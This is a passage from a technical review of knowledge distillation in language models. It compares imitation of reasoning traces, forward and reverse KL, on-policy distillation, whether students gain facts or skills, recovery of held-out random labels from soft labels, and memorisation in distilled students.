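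Masking the answer section removes very little information, so it does not show that answers have no value. In the study's OpenThoughts data, the trace makes up 77% of the tokens and the answer section only 19%. GPT-5.1 checked 100 examples and found that the trace already contained everything in the answer section in 89 of them, and the same final answer in all 100.

A student trained on the answer section alone learns to summarise a finished trace that it is given, but in the test it has to write the trace itself. This mismatch probably explains much of the low score, and it makes the condition quite different from ordinary training on questions and answers.

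Chen and colleagues also tried crude compression by cutting off the second half of every example. Across 30 comparisons, students trained on the first half scored on average 91% as high as students trained on full examples. An eight-billion-parameter student trained on OpenThoughts got 32.2% on AIME 2024 with half the text and 33.5% with all of it. Training on the shortened examples took about half the time and memory.

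The 91% is a share of the final score, not of the improvement, so it overstates how much of the teaching's effect remained. The result is still surprising, because the first half of an example almost never includes the answer section. The students must have learned during pre-training how to finish an argument.

On average, a trace first reaches the correct answer 41% to 56% of the way through the example, depending on the dataset. Much of what follows is checking and restating. Cutting the examples hurt performance more with the SkyT1 dataset, where the answer section more often adds something new. The same student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 27.8% to 22.2%.

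Training on the second half alone worked much worse. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the early tokens carry more useful information, but the comparison puts the late tokens at a disadvantage, because a student that gets only the second half starts in the middle of an argument about a question it hasn't seen.

### The hard-to-predict turns

Not every token in a trace teaches the student equally. Yu and colleagues compared the ordinary loss, −log *p*, with a simpler one, −*p*, where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The difference is clearest in how strongly each pushes up that token's logit:

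$$\text{push from } {-\log p} = 1-p, \qquad \text{push from } {-p} = p(1-p)$$

For a token to which the student assigns a probability of 90%, the two values are nearly the same, 0.10 and 0.09. For a token at 1%, they are 0.99 and about 0.01. The simpler loss therefore gives almost no weight to tokens with a low probability under the student.

The simpler loss, which ignores surprising tokens, helped when Qwen2.5-7B trained on short solutions but hurt when it trained on long traces. On solutions averaging 426 tokens, the student averaged 33.9% with the simpler loss and 19.9% with the ordinary one. On traces averaging 9,062 tokens, it got 17.0% with the simpler loss and 46.4% with the ordinary one. After training on the long traces, it also wrote about 29,000 tokens per problem with the simpler loss, compared with 14,000 with the ordinary one.

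Yu and colleagues suggest that surprising tokens in short solutions are mostly noise, while in long traces they often mark the points where the teacher changes course or stops. Their explanation fits the results, although they didn't test those tokens separately. Li and colleagues could remove all the "waits" with little loss in performance, so the words themselves are not essential. The student seems to need an example of when to abandon one line of reasoning and what to try next.

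### Form without function

In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qı̄ng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that students copy the form of reasoning without its function. The first half of the title is a Chinese idiom about someone who tries to imitate how people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets their own way of walking.

Their evidence is that people take longer over harder problems and DeepSeek-R1 writes longer traces for them. Hu and colleagues gave 14 models arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning problems for which human response times were available. They calculated the correlation *r* between the logarithms of trace length and human time. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

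| Models | Correlation with human time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six distilled students | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Six comparable models without this distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |

So the students' effort matched human effort less closely than did the effort of models that had never copied a trace. This is a drawback if the students waste time on easy problems. But all six students were more accurate than their counterparts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had lost their own ability to reason. The comparison is also not strictly before-and-after, because Hu and colleagues deliberately compared the students with instruction-tuned versions rather than the raw pre-trained models.

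They go on to claim that distillation multiplies a model's output by a fixed factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem is. They base this on six pairs of averages, one for each student, which can't show what happens from one problem to the next. It also conflicts with their main result. If each trace were simply 2.44 times as long as before, then

$$\log C_{\text{student}} = \log 2.44 + \log C_{\text{before}}$$

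where *C* is the length in tokens. Adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the students would have kept the value of 0.53. The fall to 0.34 means that distillation changed how effort varied between problems, and not just the total.

Li and colleagues' student adjusted its effort, at least between tests. After training on long traces, it wrote an average of 3,972 tokens on MATH500, the easiest of their tests, and 15,902 on AIME 2024, the hardest. Before training, it averaged 684 and 825. Its output therefore grew almost sixfold on the easy test and more than nineteenfold on the hard one. Some of the extra length may have come from traces that went in circles, but training didn't simply multiply the student's output by the same factor on every test.

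The mimicry argument is strongest as a warning about what to measure. Long, self-critical traces don't prove that a model reasons well, as the students trained on deleted and shuffled steps show. Matching the time people spend on different problems doesn't prove it either, because a model may find mental arithmetic easy and social situations hard, and should then divide its effort differently from a person.

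### The routes the teacher didn't take

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *RLKD*. At each point in a problem, a good reasoner chooses between several possible next steps and then carries one out, but a written trace shows only the steps the teacher chose. Xu and colleagues argue that a student who imitates the trace memorizes a single sequence without learning how to choose. They cite Li and colleagues' results with flawed traces as a sign that students imitate a pattern without understanding it.

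Their alternative is to reward the student for making the same choices as the teacher:

1. A language model converts both traces into a list of steps, each with a reason for the next move, a sub-question and an answer.
2. A matching step earns 1 point. A different sub-question halves this, and a different answer halves it again.
3. At the first step where the reasons for the next move don't match, the scoring stops.
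4. Training combines this score with a reward for the correct final answer.

If *k* is the number of steps before the first mismatch, the score is

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{q_i+a_i}$$

where *q*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the sub-questions differ at step *i* and 0 if they match, and *a*<sub>i</sub> does the same for the answers.

With 3,200 problems and DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 10.3% to 21.0% on AIME 2024, averaged over 64 attempts. The share of problems it solved at least once in those attempts rose from 43.3% to 70.0%. The method added only about one point to the average of a student that had already imitated 800,000 examples, from 52.4% to 53.6%. Training that student with a reward for correct answers alone added nothing.

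Xu and colleagues also compared the two methods on 3,200 examples chosen to be as unlike the tests as possible. The student trained by imitation got steadily worse on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, while the one trained with their reward improved. When they sampled 16 responses per question, DeepSeek-R1's steps varied more than those of its distilled student. Further training with their reward brought the student's variety closer to the teacher's.

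The decline under imitation shows the risk of small, badly matched training sets, but it doesn't show that imitation can teach only memorized routes. The student that scored 52.4% had learned by imitating the teacher's examples, and it also scored 50.2% on GPQA-Diamond. Yu and colleagues' students improved on mathematics after copying traces about science. They also solved more problems at least once in 16 attempts, which would be unlikely if each student had become stuck on a single route.

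The reward is also a strange way to teach branching, because it compares the student with only one teacher trace. For example, when comparing the lengths of the Danube and the Rhine, the teacher might find the Danube's first and the student the Rhine's. The order makes no difference, but if the scoring model treats the first steps as different, the student gets no points for any of its steps. So the wider variety that Xu and colleagues observed is hard to attribute to a reward for exploring other routes.

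In principle, imitation can teach a student to choose between branches if it sees enough examples. Suppose a teacher starts a certain kind of problem with algebra in 70% of its traces and with a diagram in the other 30%. The student's loss is lowest when it gives algebra a probability of 70% and a diagram 30%. Each trace shows only one opening, so the student has to learn these proportions from many traces. If the teacher also supplied its probabilities at every token, one trace could show both openings.

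## Does matching the teacher's probabilities teach facts or skills?

What a student learns from a teacher's probabilities at every token depends on how training measures the mismatch between the two models and which model writes the text. The combination that most researchers use for reasoning teaches facts slowly.

### Forward and reverse KL

With *p*<sub>T</sub> for the teacher's probabilities and *p*<sub>S</sub> for the student's, summed over all possible next tokens *v*, the two directions of KL divergence, a measure of that mismatch, are

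$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, so it grows large when the student assigns very low probability to outputs the teacher rates as likely. Reverse KL weights each disagreement by the student's probability, so it mainly penalizes the student for assigning high probability to outputs the teacher rates as unlikely.

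If the teacher opens with algebra 70% of the time and with a diagram 30%, but its student opens with algebra 99.9% of the time, forward KL is 1.46 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and reverse KL is only 0.35. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) describes this difference with the usual terms, "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL. For reasoning, dropping an option often does no harm, since one good method is enough to solve the problem.

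A missing fact is another matter. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.99, and the student gives it 0.001. Reverse KL is about 4.6 nats, so the measure itself registers a large mismatch. But training follows the gradient, and for the logit of a token *a* the two gradients are

$$\text{forward: } p_S(a)-p_T(a), \qquad \text{reverse: } p_S(a)\left[\log\frac{p_S(a)}{p_T(a)} - D_{\text{reverse}}\right]$$

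The reverse KL gradient has the student's probability as a factor. In the example, it pushes the right token up with a strength of 0.001 × (6.90 + 4.59), or about 0.0115. The forward KL gradient's strength is 0.989, roughly 86 times as much. The table repeats the calculation for students that start less wrong.

| Student's probability of the right token | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
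|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.989 | 0.0115 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 1.15 |

Reverse KL therefore does very little for an answer that the student considers almost impossible, and more than forward KL for one that it already half expects. (The 86-fold difference doesn't mean that learning takes 86 times as long, because training software usually rescales gradients, and each update affects many tokens.)

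### Letting the student write

In ordinary distillation the student trains on text the teacher wrote. In a test it has to continue its own text, mistakes included, which it has never practiced. On-policy distillation is meant to fix this:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it and supplies its probabilities at each token, given what the student has written so far.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at those positions closer to the teacher's.
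4. The changed student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) traces the idea through two research methods, GKD and MiniLLM, to a recipe from the company Thinking Machines Lab, and notes that developers now use it widely to finish training large models. They usually combine it with reverse KL, although either direction of KL would work with text from the teacher or the student.

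### Random tables and branching trees

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, built an artificial test of whether the student gains facts or skills. An ordinary language model is trained on too much text for anyone to list what it has learned, so they invented facts that could not have been in any model's training data.

Each fact is a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits. To combine two four-digit numbers, the model looks up the pair of digits at each position. With table 3, for instance, 1234 ∘₃ 5678 = 9025, where the 9 is the entry for 1 and 5. The table doesn't appear in the question and follows no rule, so a model must have memorized the entry. Tang and Yang used 20 of the 25 tables in the student's first round of training and held back five.

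The skill is combining lookups in the right order. In a chain, each step uses the previous result. In a tree, the model has to finish separate branches and then go back for an earlier result:

$$\text{chain: } ((a \circ_1 b)\circ_2 c)\circ_3 d \qquad\qquad \text{tree: } (a \circ_1 b)\circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$$

The real questions had seven operations, which allows 429 different tree shapes.

Tang and Yang first taught four small models, with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, the 20 tables and how to work through chains. One of them, Qwen3-4B, then solved every chain in the test but only 0.45% of trees. They made four teachers from each of these initial students. The first also learned the five missing tables, the second learned trees using only the familiar tables, and the third learned both. The fourth was an unchanged copy of the student, as a control. They then distilled each teacher into a fresh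 copy of its initial student, using on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

| Teacher's extra training | Test for the student | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tables | One operation with a missing table | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Missing tables | Chain of seven such operations | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Trees | Tree shapes that neither model had trained on | 79.1% | 88.1% |
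| None (control) | Same unseen tree shapes | 0.7% | not reported |

The scores are averages over the four models. Tang and Yang conclude that on-policy distillation transfers skill but not facts. The students learned to handle trees in general, since they did almost as well on new shapes as on shapes from the teacher's training (81.0%).

"Not facts" is too strong, because an operation counts as correct only if all four of its lookups are correct. If mistakes were spread evenly, Qwen3-4B's 11% would mean it recalled about 58% of the individual entries, far more than the 10% it would get by guessing. One wrong answer printed in the paper is 0135 instead of 8135, so three of the four lookups were right. The chain score adds little, because a chain of seven operations compounds the same errors.

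Still, the student had plenty of opportunity to learn. I estimate from the paper's settings that each of the 500 missing entries came up about 1,300 times during distillation, and forward KL did much better with the same questions and the same number of updates.

Trees may suit reverse KL because the teacher only has to shift probability from one operand to another. A student that hasn't learned trees works through the question from left to right. After the first operation, it takes the next number as its operand, when it should first work out the bracket containing that number. The correct operand is also in the question, so the student probably gives it a reasonable probability from the start. With a random table, by contrast, nothing in the question suggests the missing digit.

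### Changing one ingredient at a time

Tang and Yang then separately varied the direction of KL and whether the student or the teacher generated the text. For facts, the direction accounted for nearly all the difference in scores. When the student generated the text, switching from reverse to forward KL raised the score on missing tables from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. When the teacher generated it, forward KL gave almost the same results, 54.1% and 93.0%.

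For trees, they measured how improbable the student found a correct worked solution, in bits. Each bit halves the probability, so lower is better.

| Text written by | Direction | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Reverse | 2.40 | 28.13 |
| Student | Reverse | 1.77 | 25.65 |
| Teacher | Forward | 2.13 | 17.40 |
| Student | Forward | 1.15 | 13.65 |

Tang and Yang attribute the transfer of skill to the student's own writing, which helped in every comparison. For Gemma, though, switching to forward KL helped several times as much. Forward KL looks better for both purposes here, or at least no worse. Qwen3-4B solved 76.4% of unseen trees with forward KL and 76.8% with reverse KL.

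Mixtures of the two directions gave uneven results. All the scores below are for Qwen3-4B, with the student writing the text.

| Objective | Missing tables | Unseen trees |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 10.9% | 76.8% |
| Forward KL | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| GKD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | 9.1% | 70.6% |
| EOPD | 13.7% | 78.7% |
| ToDi | 64.3% | 86.4% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two. Its gradient also shrinks as the student's probability falls, to about 0.003 in the two-token example, which would explain the poor result on facts. EOPD adds forward KL only where the teacher is unsure, but this teacher was sure of the missing entries, so EOPD rarely added it where the student needed it. ToDi, the best on both tests, sets the balance between forward and reverse KL separately for every token in the vocabulary.

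The vanishing gradient probably isn't the whole explanation. A student that writes one digit at a time and guesses evenly gives the right digit a probability of 10%. At that probability, the gradient under reverse KL is still about two-thirds as strong as under forward KL.

In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) varied how hard the right token is to guess. Their teacher could read a list of 64 random codes, and the student, the same model without the list, had to memorize them. When the codes were short and made of digits, the student memorized them within 100 updates with forward KL but was still improving after 400 with reverse KL. Drawing the codes from a larger set of characters, which makes each one less probable, made the student increasingly likely to fail with reverse KL but not with forward KL. Cho and colleagues stress that this is a difference in speed. Both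 directions have the same optimum, so the student might reach it with either in a longer run.

They also found a second obstacle that appears only with long facts. If the code is 7391 and the student begins with a 4, the teacher's probabilities for the remaining digits are for codes that begin with 4. The student has to get the first digit right before it can learn the second. With forward KL, students that wrote their own text learned short codes well but failed on codes longer than a few dozen tokens. Students that trained on the correct text did not have this problem.

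The same pattern held for real documents. Cho and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about biomedical articles, scoring 1 if it ranked the right answer first, ½ if second, and so on. The untrained model averaged 0.151 without the article. Reverse KL raised this to 0.309–0.324, whoever wrote the text, and forward KL raised it to 0.450–0.479. So reverse KL did teach facts, but about half as many as forward KL in the same time.

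Most of the shortfall came from a small share of the tokens. Cho and colleagues' own method relies more on the teacher's text and forward KL only where the two models disagree strongly. The score rose from 0.324 to 0.444 even when the teacher did only 2–3% of the sampling.

### Separate places in the weights?

Tang and Yang also compared how fact training and tree training changed the weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated changes. The similarity was 0.004 to 0.046 between fact training and tree training, and 0.64 to 0.82 between forward and reverse KL on trees. In Qwen3-4B, fact training changed the last layers most, while tree training mostly changed the early and middle layers.

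They conclude that facts and skills occupy nearly separate directions. That is possible, but the result shows mainly that the two kinds of training had little in common, because two unrelated lists of millions of numbers almost always have a similarity close to zero. A stronger test would be to take a model that had learned both facts and skills, remove the changes that came from learning facts, and see whether it could still solve trees.

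### News questions and competition problems

For a more natural test, Tang and Yang gathered 201 competition mathematics problems and 809 questions about events and facts from 2026. The student was a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained one teacher on the answers to all 809 questions and the other on worked mathematical solutions.

| Model | 2026 facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 11.3% | 17.4% |
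| Fact teacher | 84.6% | 13.9% |
| Mathematics teacher | 12.2% | 43.8% |
| Student distilled from fact teacher | 9.6% | 19.4% |
| Student distilled from mathematics teacher | 10.8% | 23.9% |

The student learned no measurable facts, even though it practiced on the test questions themselves with a teacher that had memorized most of the answers. But Tang and Yang used only reverse KL, so this test can't show that forward KL would have done better. Cho and colleagues' documents are better evidence for that.

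The gain in mathematics is less certain than it looks. It is only 13 more problems out of 201, about a quarter of the gap between student and teacher. The student distilled from the fact teacher also gained four problems, even though that teacher was worse at mathematics than the student.

### When the teacher isn't sure

He and colleagues found that forward KL slows the learning of facts, which seems to contradict all this. They studied mid-training, a stage after pre-training in which a model keeps predicting the next token, but in a smaller, carefully chosen body of text. Their one-billion-parameter student trained on another 60 billion tokens in this stage. When they used distillation, half of the student's loss came from predicting the actual next token and half from matching a larger teacher's probabilities.

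The explanation starts from the teacher's entropy, a measure of how undecided it is:

$$H = -\sum_v p_T(v)\log p_T(v)$$

A teacher that splits its probability 99 to 1 between two tokens has an entropy of 0.06 nats, and one that divides it evenly among ten tokens has an entropy of 2.3 nats. In experiments by He and colleagues, teachers had low entropy on mathematics and instructions and higher entropy on ordinary web text and encyclopedia articles. The teacher's most probable token also matched the text more often where entropy was low.

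By this stage the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth with the lowest teacher entropy, but 5% in the fifth with the highest. The facts it had not learned were therefore mostly ones for which the teacher's probabilities were of little help.

The effect on training follows from the gradient. If *α* is the share of the loss that comes from the teacher, the push on the correct token under forward KL, at temperature 1, is

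$$(1-\alpha)(1-p_S) + \alpha(p_T-p_S)$$

Ordinary next-token training gives a push of 1 − *p*<sub>S</sub>, which is 0.95 for a student that gives the correct token a probability of 5%. If *α* is one half and the teacher gives that token 99%, the push is 0.945, almost the same. If the teacher also gives it 5%, the second term is zero and the push falls to 0.475, half that of ordinary training. He et al. measured a drop of about this size for the facts with the highest teacher entropy.

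### Switching between the teacher and the text

Switch Distillation, the solution from He and colleagues, uses the teacher only where it is confident. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, using reverse KL, on the fifth of tokens where the teacher's entropy is lowest. On the rest, it learns to predict the actual next token. The table gives average scores with a seven-billion-parameter teacher. The factual recall tests are closed-book. Post-training means the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are the same for every version.

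| Mid-training method | Reasoning | Factual recall | Reasoning after post-training | Factual recall after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10.5 | 27.2 | | |
| Next token only | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Half forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Half reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

All versions gained factual recall during mid-training, so distillation slowed the learning of facts but caused no net loss. The versions also differed much less in recall than in reasoning. Post-training then removed the advantage of next-token training, mainly because the version trained that way lost 2.8 points of recall, while Switch Distillation lost 1.1.

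Some of the improvement in reasoning comes from how Switch Distillation weights the tokens. It averages the two groups separately, so each token in the confident fifth counts four times as much as a token outside it. When He and colleagues weighted all tokens equally, reasoning fell by 5.4 points and recall rose by one. Choosing the tokens at random lowered reasoning by 6.5 points, so the teacher's confidence matters as well.

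The distilled models also did better on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, but much of that improvement could come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than from learning more facts. Before mid-training, the student scored 26.9% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Two comparisons, two kinds of teacher

Forward KL helps with facts in one study and hinders in the other because the studies used different baselines. Tang and Yang compared it with reverse KL, when the teacher was the student's only source for the missing tables. He and colleagues compared it with training on text that already contained the facts, so any weight they gave to the teacher reduced the weight on the correct answer. When He and colleagues compared forward KL with reverse KL, forward KL kept slightly more factual recall (29.0 against 28.5), which agrees with Tang and Yang.

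The teachers also differed in how certain they were of the facts the student lacked. Tang and Yang's teacher was trained on the missing tables until it answered every test question about them correctly. The teacher in He and colleagues' study had learned many more facts than the student overall, but was uncertain about most of those the student still lacked. Their experiments on pre-training from scratch support the idea that this difference matters. Forward KL beat next-token training on the facts the teacher was most certain of, and the advantage disappeared as the teacher's uncertainty grew.

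Forward KL from a confident teacher therefore teaches facts effectively, and someone who wants to keep facts out of a student should avoid it. Reverse KL on the student's own text transfers fewer facts, but the 58% estimate for individual table entries and Cho and colleagues' results both suggest that it still transfers many.

### A teacher with the article open

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, taught a model new facts by on-policy distillation, which shouldn't work according to the title of Tang and Yang's paper. They used Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The teacher was a copy of the student that had access to the relevant article and a correct answer, while the student had only the question.

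| Training | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Imitation of written answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed international aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. The student's success on such questions suggests that it learned the facts in a form it could use, not just the answers to particular questions.

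Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from reverse KL, but they mention that forward KL performed best in practice. If they used forward KL for these results, their findings don't conflict with Tang and Yang's. The teacher was also about as certain as a teacher can be, because it was given the answer. When the teacher was given only the article, the student's score fell from 89% to 75%.

The students picked up the teacher's phrasing as well as facts. Some began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" because the teacher had a text, though they had none themselves. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

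### Improvement without a teacher

Tang and Yang's other claim, that on-policy distillation teaches new skills, is also in dispute. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, got similar gains in mathematics without a teacher.

With reverse KL, each token the student writes in effect receives a score, log(*p*<sub>T</sub>/*p*<sub>S</sub>), which is negative if the teacher finds the token less likely than the student does. Ding and Zhang checked these scores on the final answers of Qwen3-1.7B. With a four-billion-parameter teacher, 30.6% had the wrong sign, rewarding a wrong answer or penalizing a right one. With a teacher of 235 billion parameters it was 50.6%, because that teacher disapproved of nearly everything the student wrote. Yet training only on the attempts with misleading scores worked about as well as training on all of them. (This is less odd than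 it sounds, since they checked only the final answers, and the teacher's scores for the working could still have been useful.)

They then replaced the teacher's scores with a fixed score of −0.5 for the 20% of tokens that the student had found least likely. The student improved about as much as with a teacher. A refined version, which penalizes such tokens more where the student is undecided, did better still, raising the student's average score over three competitions from 9.6% to 35.8%, compared with 22.2% for on-policy distillation.

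A method that uses no outside information can't teach a random table, so this student's gains must have come from abilities it already had. A likely source is Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode, which Ding and Zhang had switched off. With the mode on, the original model averaged 35.2%, almost the same as the trained model with it off. Training seems to have restored long, self-correcting reasoning that the model had learned earlier. This is a plausible explanation for much on-policy distillation in mathematics, but it wouldn't apply to a student that had never learned to reason this way.

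### More often right, or able to do more?

Like the students that copied long reasoning traces, a student may only have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers test this by giving the student many attempts at each problem before and after training.

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter student before and after training on three years of AIME problems. Training with one teacher raised its accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%. But when only the trained student had found an answer, they gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts and checked the working of both by hand, and found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The original student solved 73 problems, and the two trained students solved 65 and 63 of those. That difference doesn't prove that the student lost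 any ability in training, because the trained students had only 256 attempts at each problem.

The choice of teachers limits what this shows. Both were made by applying reinforcement learning to the same model the student started from, so they may have had no new abilities to pass on.

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the student's internal features, or recurring patterns of activity, before and after training. How often a feature was active changed by less than a fifth for more than 98% of the frequently used features. The study describes this as reweighting existing features, though small changes in many features could still add up to a new skill.

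Other results suggest that the gains can last as the number of attempts increases. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that they persisted or grew in some settings and reversed in others. In Shenfeld and colleagues' skill tests, the advantage remained at 128 attempts. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found substantial gains at up to 32 attempts, provided the student had first trained enough on fixed material.

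Tang and Yang's trees are the clearest evidence that a teacher can add a skill the student lacks. Before distillation, Qwen3-4B solved only 1.45% of trees even with 32 attempts, and the control teacher brought almost no improvement. The skill may still have been dormant, though. Qwen3-4B had surely seen nested brackets in pre-training, and the first round of training, which contained chains but no trees, may have taught it to ignore them. A student that had never seen brackets would be a better test.

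How much on-policy distillation helps probably also depends on the kind of mistakes the student makes. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained Qwen3 students only on mathematics problems they were currently failing and found no reliable improvement. Tang and Yang's students failed nearly every tree at first but learned to solve most of them. In a tree, the student's early steps are usually right, and the teacher can correct the step where the student takes the wrong number. In a hard mathematics problem, the student may go wrong near the start, and the teacher then has to give probabilities for continuing an argument it would never have begun.

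## Can a student learn facts that its training data never states?

A student can learn facts that appear in none of its training examples if it gets the teacher's soft labels for enough closely related examples. This has been shown most clearly with small models and random data. With ordinary text, a large language model passes on little of what it can recite. Language models can also pass hidden signals to each other, but in experiments so far these have mostly carried preferences, such as a liking for cats.

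### Labels the student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová trained teacher models on items with random labels. No rule connects an item to its label, so a teacher has to memorise every one. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the items and tested it on the rest.

In the smallest example, the items were points on a plane with three possible labels, and the student trained on 60% of them. It got about 30% of the remaining points right when trained on hard labels, which is no better than guessing, and about 50% when trained on soft labels. With 20 possible labels, it got about 6% right with hard labels and 66% with soft labels.

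A linear model with two possible labels shows where the extra information comes from. The teacher multiplies each of an item's *d* input numbers by a weight and adds the results to get a single logit:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

It answers A if *z* is positive and B if *z* is negative. Suppose *d* is 2 and the teacher's weights are 3 and −1.

| Item | Inputs | Teacher's logit | Label |
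|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 2 | A |
| Second | 1, 2 | 1 | A |
| Third (held out) | 1, 4 | −1 | B |

The student gets soft labels for the first two items only. If *p* is the probability of A at temperature *T*, the student can calculate the logit as *z* = *T* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This gives two equations, *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2 and *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 1, which only the weights 3 and −1 satisfy. Those weights give −1 for the third item, so the student correctly answers B. With hard labels, it would learn only that the first two answers were A. Weights of 1 and 1 fit those labels equally well but give the wrong answer for the third item.

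For larger linear models, the student needs as many independent logits as there are weights. If the teacher has memorised *n* items and the student trains on a share *ρ* of them, the student can work out the teacher's weights when

$$\rho n \ge d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{n}{d} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}$$

With 1,600 inputs and 80% of the data shown, the threshold is 1,600/0.8 = 2,000 items. The student trains on 1,600 of these and can infer the labels of the other 400. Behrens and Zdeborová found that the student's accuracy on held-out items reached 99% at a ratio *n*/*d* of about 1.26, or 2,016 items, close to the predicted 1.25.

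The number of items also has an upper limit, because a linear model can memorise random labels for only about 2*d* items. In the experiment, the teacher started making mistakes at about 3,136 items. Between roughly 2,000 and 3,100 items, the teacher has memorised everything and the student can recover all of it. A student that trains on less than half the items never reaches this range, since 1/*ρ* is then more than 2, but it can still do somewhat better than guessing.

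### Number triples in GPT-2

Behrens and Zdeborová also tried this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, with each sequence randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. The students started from the same pre-trained model as the teacher and trained on the teacher's soft labels at temperature 20.

| Share of sequences shown | Sequences held out | Held-out sequences classified correctly |
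|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,800 | 21.3% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 52.4% |
| 80% | 1,200 | 65.2% |

Guessing would give 0.1%. Even the first student, which trained on only 1,200 sequences, correctly classified about 1,000 others that it had never seen.

The overlap between sequences probably helped. The numbers run from 1 to 1,000, so each one appears in about 18 of the 6,000 sequences. When the teacher is given a sequence, it may assign a little extra probability to the classes of other sequences that contain the same numbers. The soft labels for the sequences shown would then contain information about the held-out ones.

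A control experiment on simpler models shows that this kind of information is specific to each item. Behrens and Zdeborová gave each item the soft label of a different item from the same class, so the most probable class was still correct but the smaller probabilities belonged to another item. In networks with one hidden layer and limited data, students trained on the real soft labels fitted their training data about as well as students trained on the shuffled ones. With enough data, the students with real labels jumped to 100% accuracy on both the shown and the held-out items, because they had learned the teacher's function.

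The students depended on the small probabilities, and recovered much less when the researchers set the smallest entries of every soft label to zero. Removing all the examples of one class from the training data did little harm, just as Hinton and colleagues' student learned about 3s without seeing any. But when the researchers kept that class's examples and deleted its probability from the soft labels of all the other classes, the student did badly on it.

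Random labels, like many facts about the world, such as the length of the Danube, can't be worked out by reasoning. But these students had unusually good conditions for recovering what the teacher had memorized. They had the full soft labels, their training items were of the same kind as the test items, and they shared the teacher's architecture. A student trained on a teacher's essays about rivers would have at most the last of these advantages.

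### Copying the memory and missing the rule

Soft labels can also pass on memorised answers instead of a skill. Behrens and Zdeborová showed this with addition modulo 113, in which you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. A small transformer (the type of network used in language models) often memorises its training examples for this task long before it finds the rule.

The teachers were trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and training stopped for some while they still relied on memorisation. With soft labels at temperature 10, their students could recover memorised answers they had never seen, in some cases all of them. But on sums the teacher hadn't memorised, the students did no better than the teacher, even after training for five times as long. At temperature 0.1, where the soft labels were practically hard labels, a student with enough examples could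 learn the rule on its own and outperform its teacher.

So the extra information in a soft label is useful only if the teacher's function is worth copying. A student that closely matches a memorising teacher learns the answers the teacher memorised but, like the teacher, can't answer anything else.

### Reciting a web page

Results differ for ordinary text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages from the web. They trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same passages. The baseline learned from the text in the ordinary way, while the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each token, using forward KL at temperature 2.

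They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

| Model | Passages memorised | Share of the million |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3,327 | 0.33% |
| Baseline | 1,698 | 0.17% |
| Distilled student | 706 | 0.07% |

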